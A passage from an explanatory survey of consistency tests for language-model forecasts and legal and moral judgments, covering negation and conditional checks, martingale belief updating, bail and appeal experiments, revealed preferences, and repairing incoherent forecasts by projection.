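| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | o1-mini, 2024 questions | GPT-4o, 2028 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 | 58% | 49% |
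| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same forecast | 56% | 37% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) | 27% | 7% |
| And | Pr(A and B) is no higher than Pr(A) or Pr(B), and no lower than Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | Pr(A or B) is no lower than Pr(A) or Pr(B), and no higher than their sum | 48% | 36% |
| And-or | Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B) | 65% | 46% |
| But | Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B but not A) | 60% | 58% |
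| Conditional | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) × Pr(C given A and B) = Pr(A, B and C) | 30% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | Pr(A) = Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) + Pr(A given not B) × Pr(not B) | 47% | 35% |

Fluri and colleagues expected more complicated checks to be harder, which held for GPT-4o but not for o1-mini. Results also depend on the metric. GPT-4o failed 65% of the double conditional sets under the arbitrage metric and 89% under the frequentist one. Using a variety of checks helps catch uninformative forecasts. Answering 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but it fails the conditional check, which would require 50% of 50% to equal 50%.

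Some of the failures may be caused by the questions rather than the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to write detailed terms for a combined event that match the terms of its parts, and only the newest models of the time could do it. The title of one of their published example questions is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its terms count a landing on any day up to the end of 2030. A forecaster could reasonably give different probabilities depending on which date it used.

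Because more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores on resolved questions, Paleka and colleagues built a benchmark of questions whose answers aren't known yet. It contains 900 questions written as if on October 1, 2024, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028. From these they made 3,000 sets, 300 for each check. Answers leaking into training data can't make this benchmark useless, as they can an ordinary one, because there are no answers yet. A developer could still train a model to pass the published checks, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret in later versions.

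### Why a rational forecast has no expected direction

All ten checks compare forecasts made at one moment, but a forecaster that revises its probabilities as news arrives can also be inconsistent over time. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let Iₜ be everything the forecaster knows at time t. A rational forecaster's probability is its expectation of X given what it knows, pₜ = E[X | Iₜ]. What it should expect its next forecast to be is then

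E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[X | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[X | Iₜ] = pₜ.

The middle step holds because the forecaster's expectation tomorrow, averaged over everything it might learn by then, equals its expectation today, provided it forgets nothing in between. A sequence whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale.

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and expects a poll tomorrow that is equally likely to be good or bad. If a good poll would raise the forecast to 80%, a bad one must lower it to 40%, since the average of 80 and 40 is 60. This is the expected-evidence check from the table, with the poll as B. A forecaster that expected tomorrow's forecast to average 70% should already raise today's to 70%. The forecast can still change by a large or predictable amount, as long as the expected change, counting rises and falls, is zero.

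This has a consequence for how much forecasts should move, which the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin put into an identity. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, derive it as follows, here for an event with two outcomes. Measure the forecaster's uncertainty by uₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Measure movement by the squared change in the forecast. Because the expected value of pₜ₊₁ is pₜ,

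E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² | Iₜ] = E[pₜ₊₁² | Iₜ] − pₜ² = uₜ − E[uₜ₊₁ | Iₜ].

Summing over all the steps shows that the expected total movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. This holds for any kind of news and over any stretch of time, so an evaluator can compare movement with the reduction in uncertainty before the event happens.

A forecast might go from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5, and then to 1 when the event happens. The changes are 0.3, −0.3 and 0.5, so the movement is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.43. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero. The movement is much larger than this reduction in uncertainty, though under the identity the two are equal on average.

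That doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake, because a rational forecaster will sometimes follow this path. For example, the first piece of news might move the forecast to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. From 0.8, the next piece of news moves it to 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise returns it to 0.5, which keeps the expected value at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. From 0.2, it moves to 0 with a probability of 60% and otherwise returns to 0.5. From 0.5, the last piece of news moves it to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The total movement is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 in 60% of cases and 0.43 in the other 40%. The average is 0.6 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.43 = 0.25, exactly the reduction in uncertainty.

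Over many questions the luck averages out. On 100 independent questions that follow this process, the average movement would rarely differ from 0.25 by more than 0.03. A forecaster whose average movement was 0.43 would be changing its mind too much. If a forecaster moves too little for the amount of uncertainty that disappears, it is becoming surer without having learned enough.

Useless forecasters can pass this test. If a forecaster answers 50% every day until the event is settled, its forecast moves once, by 0.5, and the movement of 0.25 equals the reduction in uncertainty. A forecaster can also fail despite updating correctly, because the expectation in the derivation uses the forecaster's own probabilities, while the test averages over what actually happens. Someone who starts out 90% sure that each new drug works, when only half do, will lose confidence in a predictable way even if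 they apply Bayes' rule perfectly. A clear failure over many questions therefore shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the starting beliefs rather than the updating.

### Entrenchment and overreaction in language models

He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models talk themselves into what they already believe. They fitted a straight line to the beliefs that models expressed while reasoning:

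change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error.

If changes in belief are unpredictable, the slope M is zero. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, a pattern called belief entrenchment. A negative M means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise.

Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, were tested on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference had accepted a scientific paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with one of three prompts. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. Two people also rated a small sample, and their ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72.

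The slope M was positive in 51 of the 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. A slope of 0.037 means that a belief of 80% gains about two percentage points per reasoning step relative to a belief of 20%. The prompts made little difference overall. The average slope was 0.082 with a prompt that told the models to favour their initial view and 0.072 with one that encouraged critical thinking. Oddly, all three negative slopes came from the prompt to favour the initial view, on paper decisions.

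The debates showed no clear entrenchment in forecasting. None of the 18 slopes was statistically distinguishable from zero, though the estimates were much less precise than those for step-by-step reasoning.

The models in this study received no new evidence while they reasoned, and He and colleagues could measure only the confidence expressed in the text. A model that hedges at the start and commits at the end would produce a positive slope even if its view never changed. The growing confidence is still a problem for readers, because it gives the impression that the model found something by reasoning.

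Multiple-choice questions need no judge, because the probability of each option can be read directly from the model's output. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its own answers give it no new information about the question, so the probabilities for the tenth answer, averaged over many such sequences, should be the same as for the first. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

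Kim and colleagues reduced this drift in two ways, neither of which uses correct answers. One method begins the sequence with a few answers that the model had given separately. The other fine-tunes the model to pull its early probabilities towards its later ones. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, so lower is better.

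| Method | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asked once, in the ordinary way | 78% | 0.107 |
| Asked repeatedly | 50% | 0.127 |
| Asked repeatedly, after five separate answers | 78% | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, after five separate answers | 77% | 0.067 |

Starting with five separate answers made the model steadier but less well calibrated than asking it once. On TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test, however, the same change nearly halved the calibration error, from 0.246 to 0.128. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound probabilities but not sufficient. A model can be consistently overconfident. Their measurements also don't establish the full property, because an average can stay constant while individual sequences drift in opposite directions.

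Akke and colleagues studied models that do receive new evidence. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds and saw the results, drawn from existing datasets, after each one. After each round, a smaller model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated how likely that model thought each ingredient or setting was to belong to the best combination. This produced estimates from 13,484 pieces of reasoning, covering six of the study's seven datasets.

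Random errors in a judge's readings distort both martingale tests, and this flaw had to be dealt with before these beliefs could be used. If today's reading is too high by accident, tomorrow's will probably be lower, so high readings tend to come before falls and the slope M becomes negative. The errors also add false movement, 2σ² per step if each reading has an error with variance σ². Both effects make a rational agent look as if it overreacts.

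Akke and colleagues confirmed this by simulating 300 campaigns of a perfectly rational agent and adding noise to its beliefs. The ordinary slope was −0.035, although the true value is zero, and the movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 0.024 per step. To correct the slope, they predicted each change from the belief one step earlier, whose error is unrelated to the errors in that change. To correct the movement, they estimated the noise from successive changes, which share one reading's error with opposite signs, and subtracted it. The corrected values were 0.002 and −0.001, both indistinguishable from zero. They credit Claude Opus 4.8 with noticing the bias during a search for bugs, though its proposed correction was incomplete.

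Even after the correction, all five models overreacted to new data on every dataset. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first round as after later ones. Overconfident starting beliefs could explain part of the overreaction, but the models also overreacted when the researchers replaced the chemistry with meaningless labels, such as car brands and kinds of tree, which left them no relevant knowledge to be overconfident about.

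This finding and that of He and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies tested different situations. Models that reasoned without new evidence became more confident in their first view, while models given new results put too much weight on them. The noise that Akke and colleagues identified cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, because it lowers the slope. The true slopes may therefore be somewhat larger than reported.

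### Forecasts that change what they predict

Every test so far assumes that asking for a forecast does not affect the event. But a published forecast that a bank will probably fail can cause its customers to withdraw their money, and a flood forecast can lead a city to strengthen its defences. Machine learning researchers call forecasts that affect what they predict performative predictions.

A forecast that affects the event it predicts is accurate only if it is still right after people react to it. Let f(p) be the true probability of the event after people hear the forecast p. An accurate forecast is a fixed point, a value for which f(p) = p, and there may be more than one. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 30%, and a 90% chance if it is 30% or higher, because customers then panic. Forecasts of 2% and 90% would both be accurate.

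There may also be no fixed point. If an airline repairs its planes whenever the forecast of an accident is high, a high forecast makes the accident unlikely and a low one leaves it likely. If the reaction switches suddenly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. If f, the probability of the event as a function of the forecast, is continuous, at least one fixed point exists, because a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

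Fluri and colleagues point out that their method does not work for forecasts of this kind, because it asks separate copies of the model related questions in parallel. One copy might give the bank a 2% chance of failing, and another might give it a 10% chance of surviving. These add up to 12% instead of 100%, a severe violation of the negation rule, yet each forecast would be accurate if it were the only one published. A violation proves an error only if there is one set of correct answers, and in this case there are two.

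The tests over time fail for a related reason. A forecaster that knows its announcement will alarm people can predict which way its probability will move afterward. Unless it has already settled on a fixed point, its forecasts will not be a martingale, even though it has reasoned correctly at each moment.

Fluri and colleagues consider the problem critical for superhuman models whose advice guides important decisions. People would act on the forecasts, and might refuse to act on them after finding an inconsistency. An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by stating in every question which forecast, if any, the public will have heard. The ordinary rules of probability then apply to all answers that share the same assumption. But the model must still predict how people would react to each announcement, and the evaluator can observe only one of those reactions.

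## Consistency tests for legal, moral and policy judgments

Many legal and moral judgments, unlike most forecasts, can never be checked against an outcome. Once a suspect is in jail, for example, no one can observe whether he would have reoffended if released. In other cases everyone knows the facts and people still disagree about the right decision, as when appeal judges read the same documents and split two to one.

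When each question has one correct answer, a failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong. Disputed legal, moral and policy questions may have several defensible answers, so the tester needs a rule that every defensible set of answers obeys. For example, people who disagree about whether a burglar should get bail can still agree that a second burglary should not help his case. A judge who breaks that rule holds a combination of views that neither side would defend, even if each decision looks reasonable on its own.

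Courts are starting to face the problem. In a survey covered in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, one in three US federal judges permitted or encouraged AI use in their chambers, and 20% formally prohibited it. Most of the judges surveyed did not yet routinely use AI in deciding cases.

### Human rights cases and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues ran two legal experiments. In one, they used a small language model for legal text to build a classifier that predicts from a list of facts whether a case involved a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. It was right on about 82% of the test cases. They then had GPT-3.5 reword one fact in each of 500 cases without changing its meaning, and checked the rewordings by hand.

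Each case went through 30 tests that reworded a randomly chosen fact, and the prediction flipped only where it had been close to 50%. But rewording the fact to which the classifier gave the most weight, according to its internal attention values, flipped half of the "no violation" predictions and 7% of the "violation" predictions. A tester without access to those internals would probably have concluded that wording hardly mattered.

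The other experiment tested bail decisions. Fluri and colleagues took the records of 1,560 suspects and wrote ten altered versions of each, five more serious and five less serious. They changed the current charge, the number of earlier crimes or the number of juvenile charges, but not the suspect's age or sex. GPT-3.5 then decided whether to release each person.

Earlier studies with the same data had asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail instead, because reoffending might not follow a strict rule. Beyond some point, an extra crime on someone's record could conceivably lower their true chance of reoffending, though this is unlikely. But they considered it clearly unfair to grant someone bail because their record got worse.

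In 78 of the 1,560 cases (5%), the model's answer moved in the wrong direction for at least one altered record. For example, one suspect would have received bail if he had committed an additional crime. Only ten of the 78 were outright reversals, three from no to yes and seven from yes to no. In the rest, the model moved to or from "undecided". Each case involved ten comparisons, so the failure rate per comparison is well below 5%.

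Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to the small number of facts in each record, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule, so the rate doesn't show that the model was good at bail decisions. They still consider it unacceptable in real use for even one defendant to be better off with more crimes.

### Language models as judges

Newer studies give language models whole legal disputes. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They condensed each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, changed the names, and gave each model the same text 20 times, with the settings that should make its answers least random. Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

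A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which a model had decided the same case both ways, and found no unsound legal analysis. The model had weighed the same interests differently, for example when deciding whether a limit on advertising went further than necessary. The inconsistency therefore doesn't show that either answer contains a legal mistake. It is still a serious fault in a judge, because chance determines which party loses. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare it to a Virginia judge who lost his post for settling a custody question by tossing a coin.

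Instability is of limited use as a warning that a question is hard, because the three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, about twice as many as chance would produce, so instability reflects the individual model more than the difficulty of the case. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, makes the related point that because lawyers can measure a model's uncertainty, they can choose when to be sceptical of it.

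Courts are also supposed to reach the same decision whichever side's argument they read first. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models do so, using 15 split appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, and in 11% to 18% for the large commercial models.

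Some of those changes would have happened without the swap. As a baseline, Suttle and Lillis had each model judge a case repeatedly without any arguments and measured how often it gave its most common answer. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 92% of the time. Two runs of such a model can disagree up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of the time, so chance could explain all of the 11% of verdicts that changed with the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, gave its most common answer 97% of the time. Chance would therefore reverse at most 6% of its verdicts, and the observed 18% points to a real effect of order. The baseline is imperfect, because arguments may make a model more or less steady. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of 25 models that grade text, makes a similar comparison by scoring each model against its agreement with itself. Rewording the request still reduced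 agreement on all four of its tasks.

In the same study, Suttle and Lillis also measured how much a verdict depended on which model had written the arguments, since a judge should not simply side with the better advocate. GPT-5 nano, with minimal reasoning, was the least swayed, but it also changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order changed. It seems to have resisted the stronger advocate because it could not tell which one was stronger, so steadiness on this measure is not necessarily a sign of good judgment.

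### Treating like cases alike

A fair court should ignore some facts and respond to others. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, built 177,100 case descriptions from 1,100 Chinese court documents by changing one detail at a time. The 65 kinds of detail included the defendant's sex and ethnicity and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers excluded crimes for which a detail is legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is to a charge of accepting bribes.

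In one study, 16 models gave verdicts on cases. The study measured inconsistency, or how often the output changed when a detail of the case changed, separately from bias, a systematic shift for or against one group. Both were widespread, but the more inconsistent models tended to be less biased. A possible explanation is that an inconsistent model changes its sentences in every direction, while a consistent one adds the same few months for the same group each time. Models whose sentences were closer to those of human judges were also more biased, so matching the available human answers more closely did not make them fairer.

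A model that gives every defendant the same verdict will pass a test that only rewards keeping the verdict unchanged. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs changes that should not affect a verdict, such as a reworded statement or the defendant's wealth, with changes that should, such as self-defence or a switch between intent and negligence. The basic score for the second kind gives credit for any change of verdict, even to another wrong one, so the paper also checks whether the model cites the correct statute.

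### Revealed preferences

Economists have their own way to test choices when nobody can say what the right choice is. They ask whether a person's purchases could all come from one set of preferences. Suppose a shopper buys food twice:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $10 | $8 |
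| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have had the second basket and $2 in change, so she apparently liked the first basket better. In week 2 she could have had the first basket and $2 in change, but she bought the second. No stable preference explains both purchases if she would always rather have more food than less.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this to any number of purchases. Let xₜ be the basket bought at prices pₜ, so pₜ·xₛ is what basket s would have cost at those prices. Basket t is revealed preferred to basket s if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from t to s. GARP requires that if t is revealed preferred to s, then t was not strictly cheaper than s when the shopper bought s.

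Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that always rises as the basket grows would make every purchase the best affordable one. The two conditions are also equivalent to finding numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ for which

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases.

For the shopper, this requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. If a set of choices passes, no other test of the same choices can show them to be irrational in this sense, as with de Finetti's theorem and the Dutch book penalty.

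The critical cost efficiency index is the usual measure of how inconsistent a set of choices is. It multiplies every budget by the same factor and reports the largest factor at which the contradiction disappears. The shopper's index is 0.8 because the other basket cost $8, which is 80% of $10. Isaiah Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, higher than people in comparable experiments. That study used only two goods and few budgets, which leaves little room for contradictions. Andrews also reports that giving a model a specialist role, such as "economist", makes its choices substantially less consistent.

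Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the method to morality. He asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements. Two were that it is acceptable to use personal data without consent if society benefits greatly, and to restrict individual autonomy for the general welfare. Each model first answered freely, then went through 160 rounds in which it had to pick one of 100 sets of five answers, each of which used up a budget of 12 points. In some rounds, agreement with the first statement counted double, so the answers 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2 used exactly 12 points. Because the highest answer to a moral question is not necessarily the ideal one, other rounds measured some answers by their distance from 5 instead of from 0.

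Choosing from 100 options can force violations, because the option a consistent model would have picked may be missing. Seror therefore compared each model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 simulated models that picked at random from the same options. Two models did better than 99% of the random ones, five more better than 95%, and another two better than 90%. He concludes that at least one model from each major provider acts as if it had approximately stable moral preferences.

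That reading is generous, because 30 of the 39 models did not clear even the lowest bar. Some of them picked option 1 in every round, and one wrote that its choice was "just a random selection". Seven models cleared the 95% bar, which is evidence of some structure, since about two would have done so by luck if all 39 had answered at random.

### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models that judge A worse than B and B worse than C also judge A worse than C. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, giving 21 pairs to compare. The team used six sets of descriptions, from most to least severe, and presented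 each pair in both orders, which gave 60 complete sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking. If a model's preference in each pair were random, this would happen in about 0.2% of sets (7! rankings out of 2²¹ possible patterns), so the models were not answering at random. But in only eight sets did the model favour the worse-ranked act with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking or the contradictions in 26 of 30 comparisons. For one set, Grok put physical harm at the top in one order and second from the bottom in the other.

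Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models produced a clean ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much like most people. A small example shows how an average can be tidier than anything that went into it:

| | A judged worse than B | B judged worse than C | A judged worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
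| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Both sets are circular, but their average ranks A, B and C in order. For three of the four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's own sets. Shuffling the order of the options, as *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) does to remove the influence of position, can balance out that influence without showing how large it was.

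The models in Wasson and colleagues' study answered without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for models that deliberate. The study's models also had to choose an option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends", and these answers made up 48% to 100% of stated preferences, depending on the model. Some apparent contradictions may therefore come from forcing models to choose when they have no preference.

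### Unjust rules and missed distinctions

Consistent judgments can still be unjust. A judge who denies bail to everyone passes the bail test, and so does one who denies it to everyone from a particular town, unless the tester varies the town. A shopper whose choices satisfy GARP has some utility function, but Andrews stresses that for an AI system such an objective "could be terrible". Later events will expose a bad forecaster whose predictions are coherent, but an unjust judge whose rulings are coherent may go undetected, because no later event shows that a sentence was too long. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests models on legal documents, separates questions that a model always gets right from those on which it keeps repeating the same mistake, but this requires an answer key.

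The opposite mistake is to call a decision inconsistent because the tester overlooked a good reason for it. The shopper's two baskets make sense if she had guests in week 2 who don't eat bread. A model that ranks loyalty above fairness for serious wrongs and below it for minor ones may be confused, or it may be drawing a sound distinction. Wasson and colleagues leave that question to experts in ethics.

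Whether a feature should affect a judgment can itself be disputed. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with professional judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, and the judges did the opposite. The model would therefore pass a test that treats sympathy as irrelevant, and the judges would fail it. The commentary in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* allows that the judges' response may show either human fallibility or superior wisdom.

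Consistency checks therefore still require moral judgment, but about which facts ought to affect the verdict rather than about the verdict itself. This is progress when people who disagree about verdicts agree about which facts matter, as almost everyone does about the extra burglary. When they also disagree about which facts matter, as they do about mercy, a violation shows only that the model and the tester disagree.

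## Repairing inconsistent forecasts and answers

Researchers who treat consistency as evidence of correctness also claim that making inconsistent answers consistent improves their accuracy. A theorem supports part of this claim for probability forecasts.

### The nearest coherent forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. On a graph, this pair is the point (0.6, 0.6). The coherent pairs lie on the line from (1, 0), where the event is certain, to (0, 1), where it is impossible. The nearest point on that line is (0.5, 0.5). Moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones is called projection.

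If the event happens, the squared errors of the original forecasts are 0.16 and 0.36, which add up to 0.52. If it doesn't, the two errors swap places and the total is the same. After projection each error is 0.25, so the total is 0.50 either way. We therefore know before the outcome that the repaired forecasts will have the lower total error.

The reason is Pythagoras's theorem. The two possible outcomes are the ends of the line, and the move from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.5) is at right angles to it. The total squared error is the squared distance from the forecasts to the outcome, so

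0.52 = 0.02 + 0.50,

where 0.02 is the squared length of the move. With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a region whose corners are possible outcomes. For any outcome v, incoherent forecasts f and their projection g,

‖v − g‖² ≤ ‖v − f‖² − ‖g − f‖².

The total squared error therefore falls by at least the squared size of the correction. Projection moves the World Cup forecasts of 50% and 40% to 45% each. This lowers the total squared error by 0.005 if Argentina wins the tournament or goes out in the group stage, and by 0.105 if it survives the group stage and then loses.

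Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a version of this for every proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but absolute error is not, because someone who believes 60% can expect a smaller absolute error by saying 65%. Under any proper rule, for each incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better in every outcome, and no other set scores at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. The proof applies to scores that are sums over separate events, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scores that are not.

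The best repair depends on the scoring rule. For forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its opposite, the best repair under squared error adds the same amount to both, giving 0.94 and 0.06. Under the logarithmic score, which Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage metric uses, the best repair gives about 0.966 and 0.034.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers the total error over a set of questions, so the error on any one question can still rise. In the first example, if the event happens, the error on the original question rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The total error still falls because the error on the opposite question drops from 0.36 to 0.25, but someone who cares only about the original question gets a worse forecast.

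Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, make this objection with an election example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Projection sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it worse. The total squared distance from the true probabilities still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but only because the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens.

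The gain that projection guarantees is often small. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for opposite events fail Paleka and colleagues' check, but projecting them lowers the average squared error (the Brier score) by only 0.0025. The forecasters in their study had Brier scores of roughly 0.2.

The guarantee also fails if the questions do not have the logical relation that the repair assumes. If the two questions in the first example are worded carelessly, both events could happen. In that case, the original forecasts would have a total error of 0.32, and the "repaired" ones would have 0.50.

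### Repairing and weighting human forecasts

Researchers tested these repairs on human forecasts long before language models, usually to combine the opinions of a panel. Averaging works well if each expert is coherent and answers every question, but *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* points out that real experts may be incoherent and may skip questions. Suppose Alice gives event A a 75% chance and event B 20%. Bob gives A 60% and "A and B" 40%. Chris gives both B and "A and B" no chance. Each of them is coherent, but their average forecasts are 10% for B and 20% for "A and B", which is impossible because "A and B" can't be more likely than B.

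Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed pooling all the forecasts and replacing them with the nearest coherent set. The exact calculation is infeasible for large panels, so Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, break it into small pieces. Their algorithm takes at most three related events at a time, such as A, B and "A and B", and replaces their forecasts with the nearest coherent ones. It cycles through these groups until the forecasts settle. No step can raise the total squared error, whichever events occur. A pool covering 1,598 different events took about ten seconds, compared with several hours for an earlier method.

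They applied it to five panels of students, basketball fans and homeowners. Each person forecast 34 events, of which 24 were combinations such as "A or not B". The table shows average Brier scores.

| Panel's subject | People | Original forecasts | Each person repaired | Simple average | Pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| The economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
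| Basketball, game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's forecasts separately lowered the error by 9% to 19%. Pooling and repairing the forecasts gave an error 3% to 14% lower than simple averaging. The theorem guarantees both improvements, so the experiment shows only how large they are. The gap between a person's average forecast for events that happened and for events that did not is better evidence, because the theorem doesn't cover it. Repairing each person's forecasts widened this gap in all five panels.

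Even so, making each person's forecasts coherent did not make poor forecasts good. The panels on share prices and housing scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, both before and after the repair.

How much a person's judgments must change to become coherent can also indicate how far to trust that person. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) repaired people's judgments, then gave more weight to people whose original judgments were more coherent. The result was up to 30% better than a simple average. The participants were 58 psychology students, who judged four statements on each of 60 topics. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was.

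In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed the data to separate the effect of the weights from that of the repair. They repaired everyone's answers first, then compared weighted and unweighted averages. One of their formulas gives each person a weight of e^(−βι), where ι is how far the repair moved their answers and β sets how strongly incoherence lowers the weight. If β is 10, someone who gave 60% to both a statement and its opposite gets about a quarter of the weight of a perfectly coherent person. In the best case, weighting alone cut the average absolute error by 21.4%.

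That case weighted people by their coherence on the topic in question. Weighting them by their coherence on the other 59 topics helped little, so coherence was mainly a sign of knowing a particular answer and much less a sign of good judgment in general. Weighting also worked better when the experimenters spread a topic's four statements through the session than when they presented them together. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who know the answer will be coherent without trying, while people who are guessing have to remember their earlier guesses to stay coherent. By the same reasoning, a language model's coherence is more informative if it answers the related questions in separate conversations.

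Weighting has worked on a much larger scale. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011) combined nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to people the researchers rated as more credible made the combined forecasts more accurate than repair without weighting.

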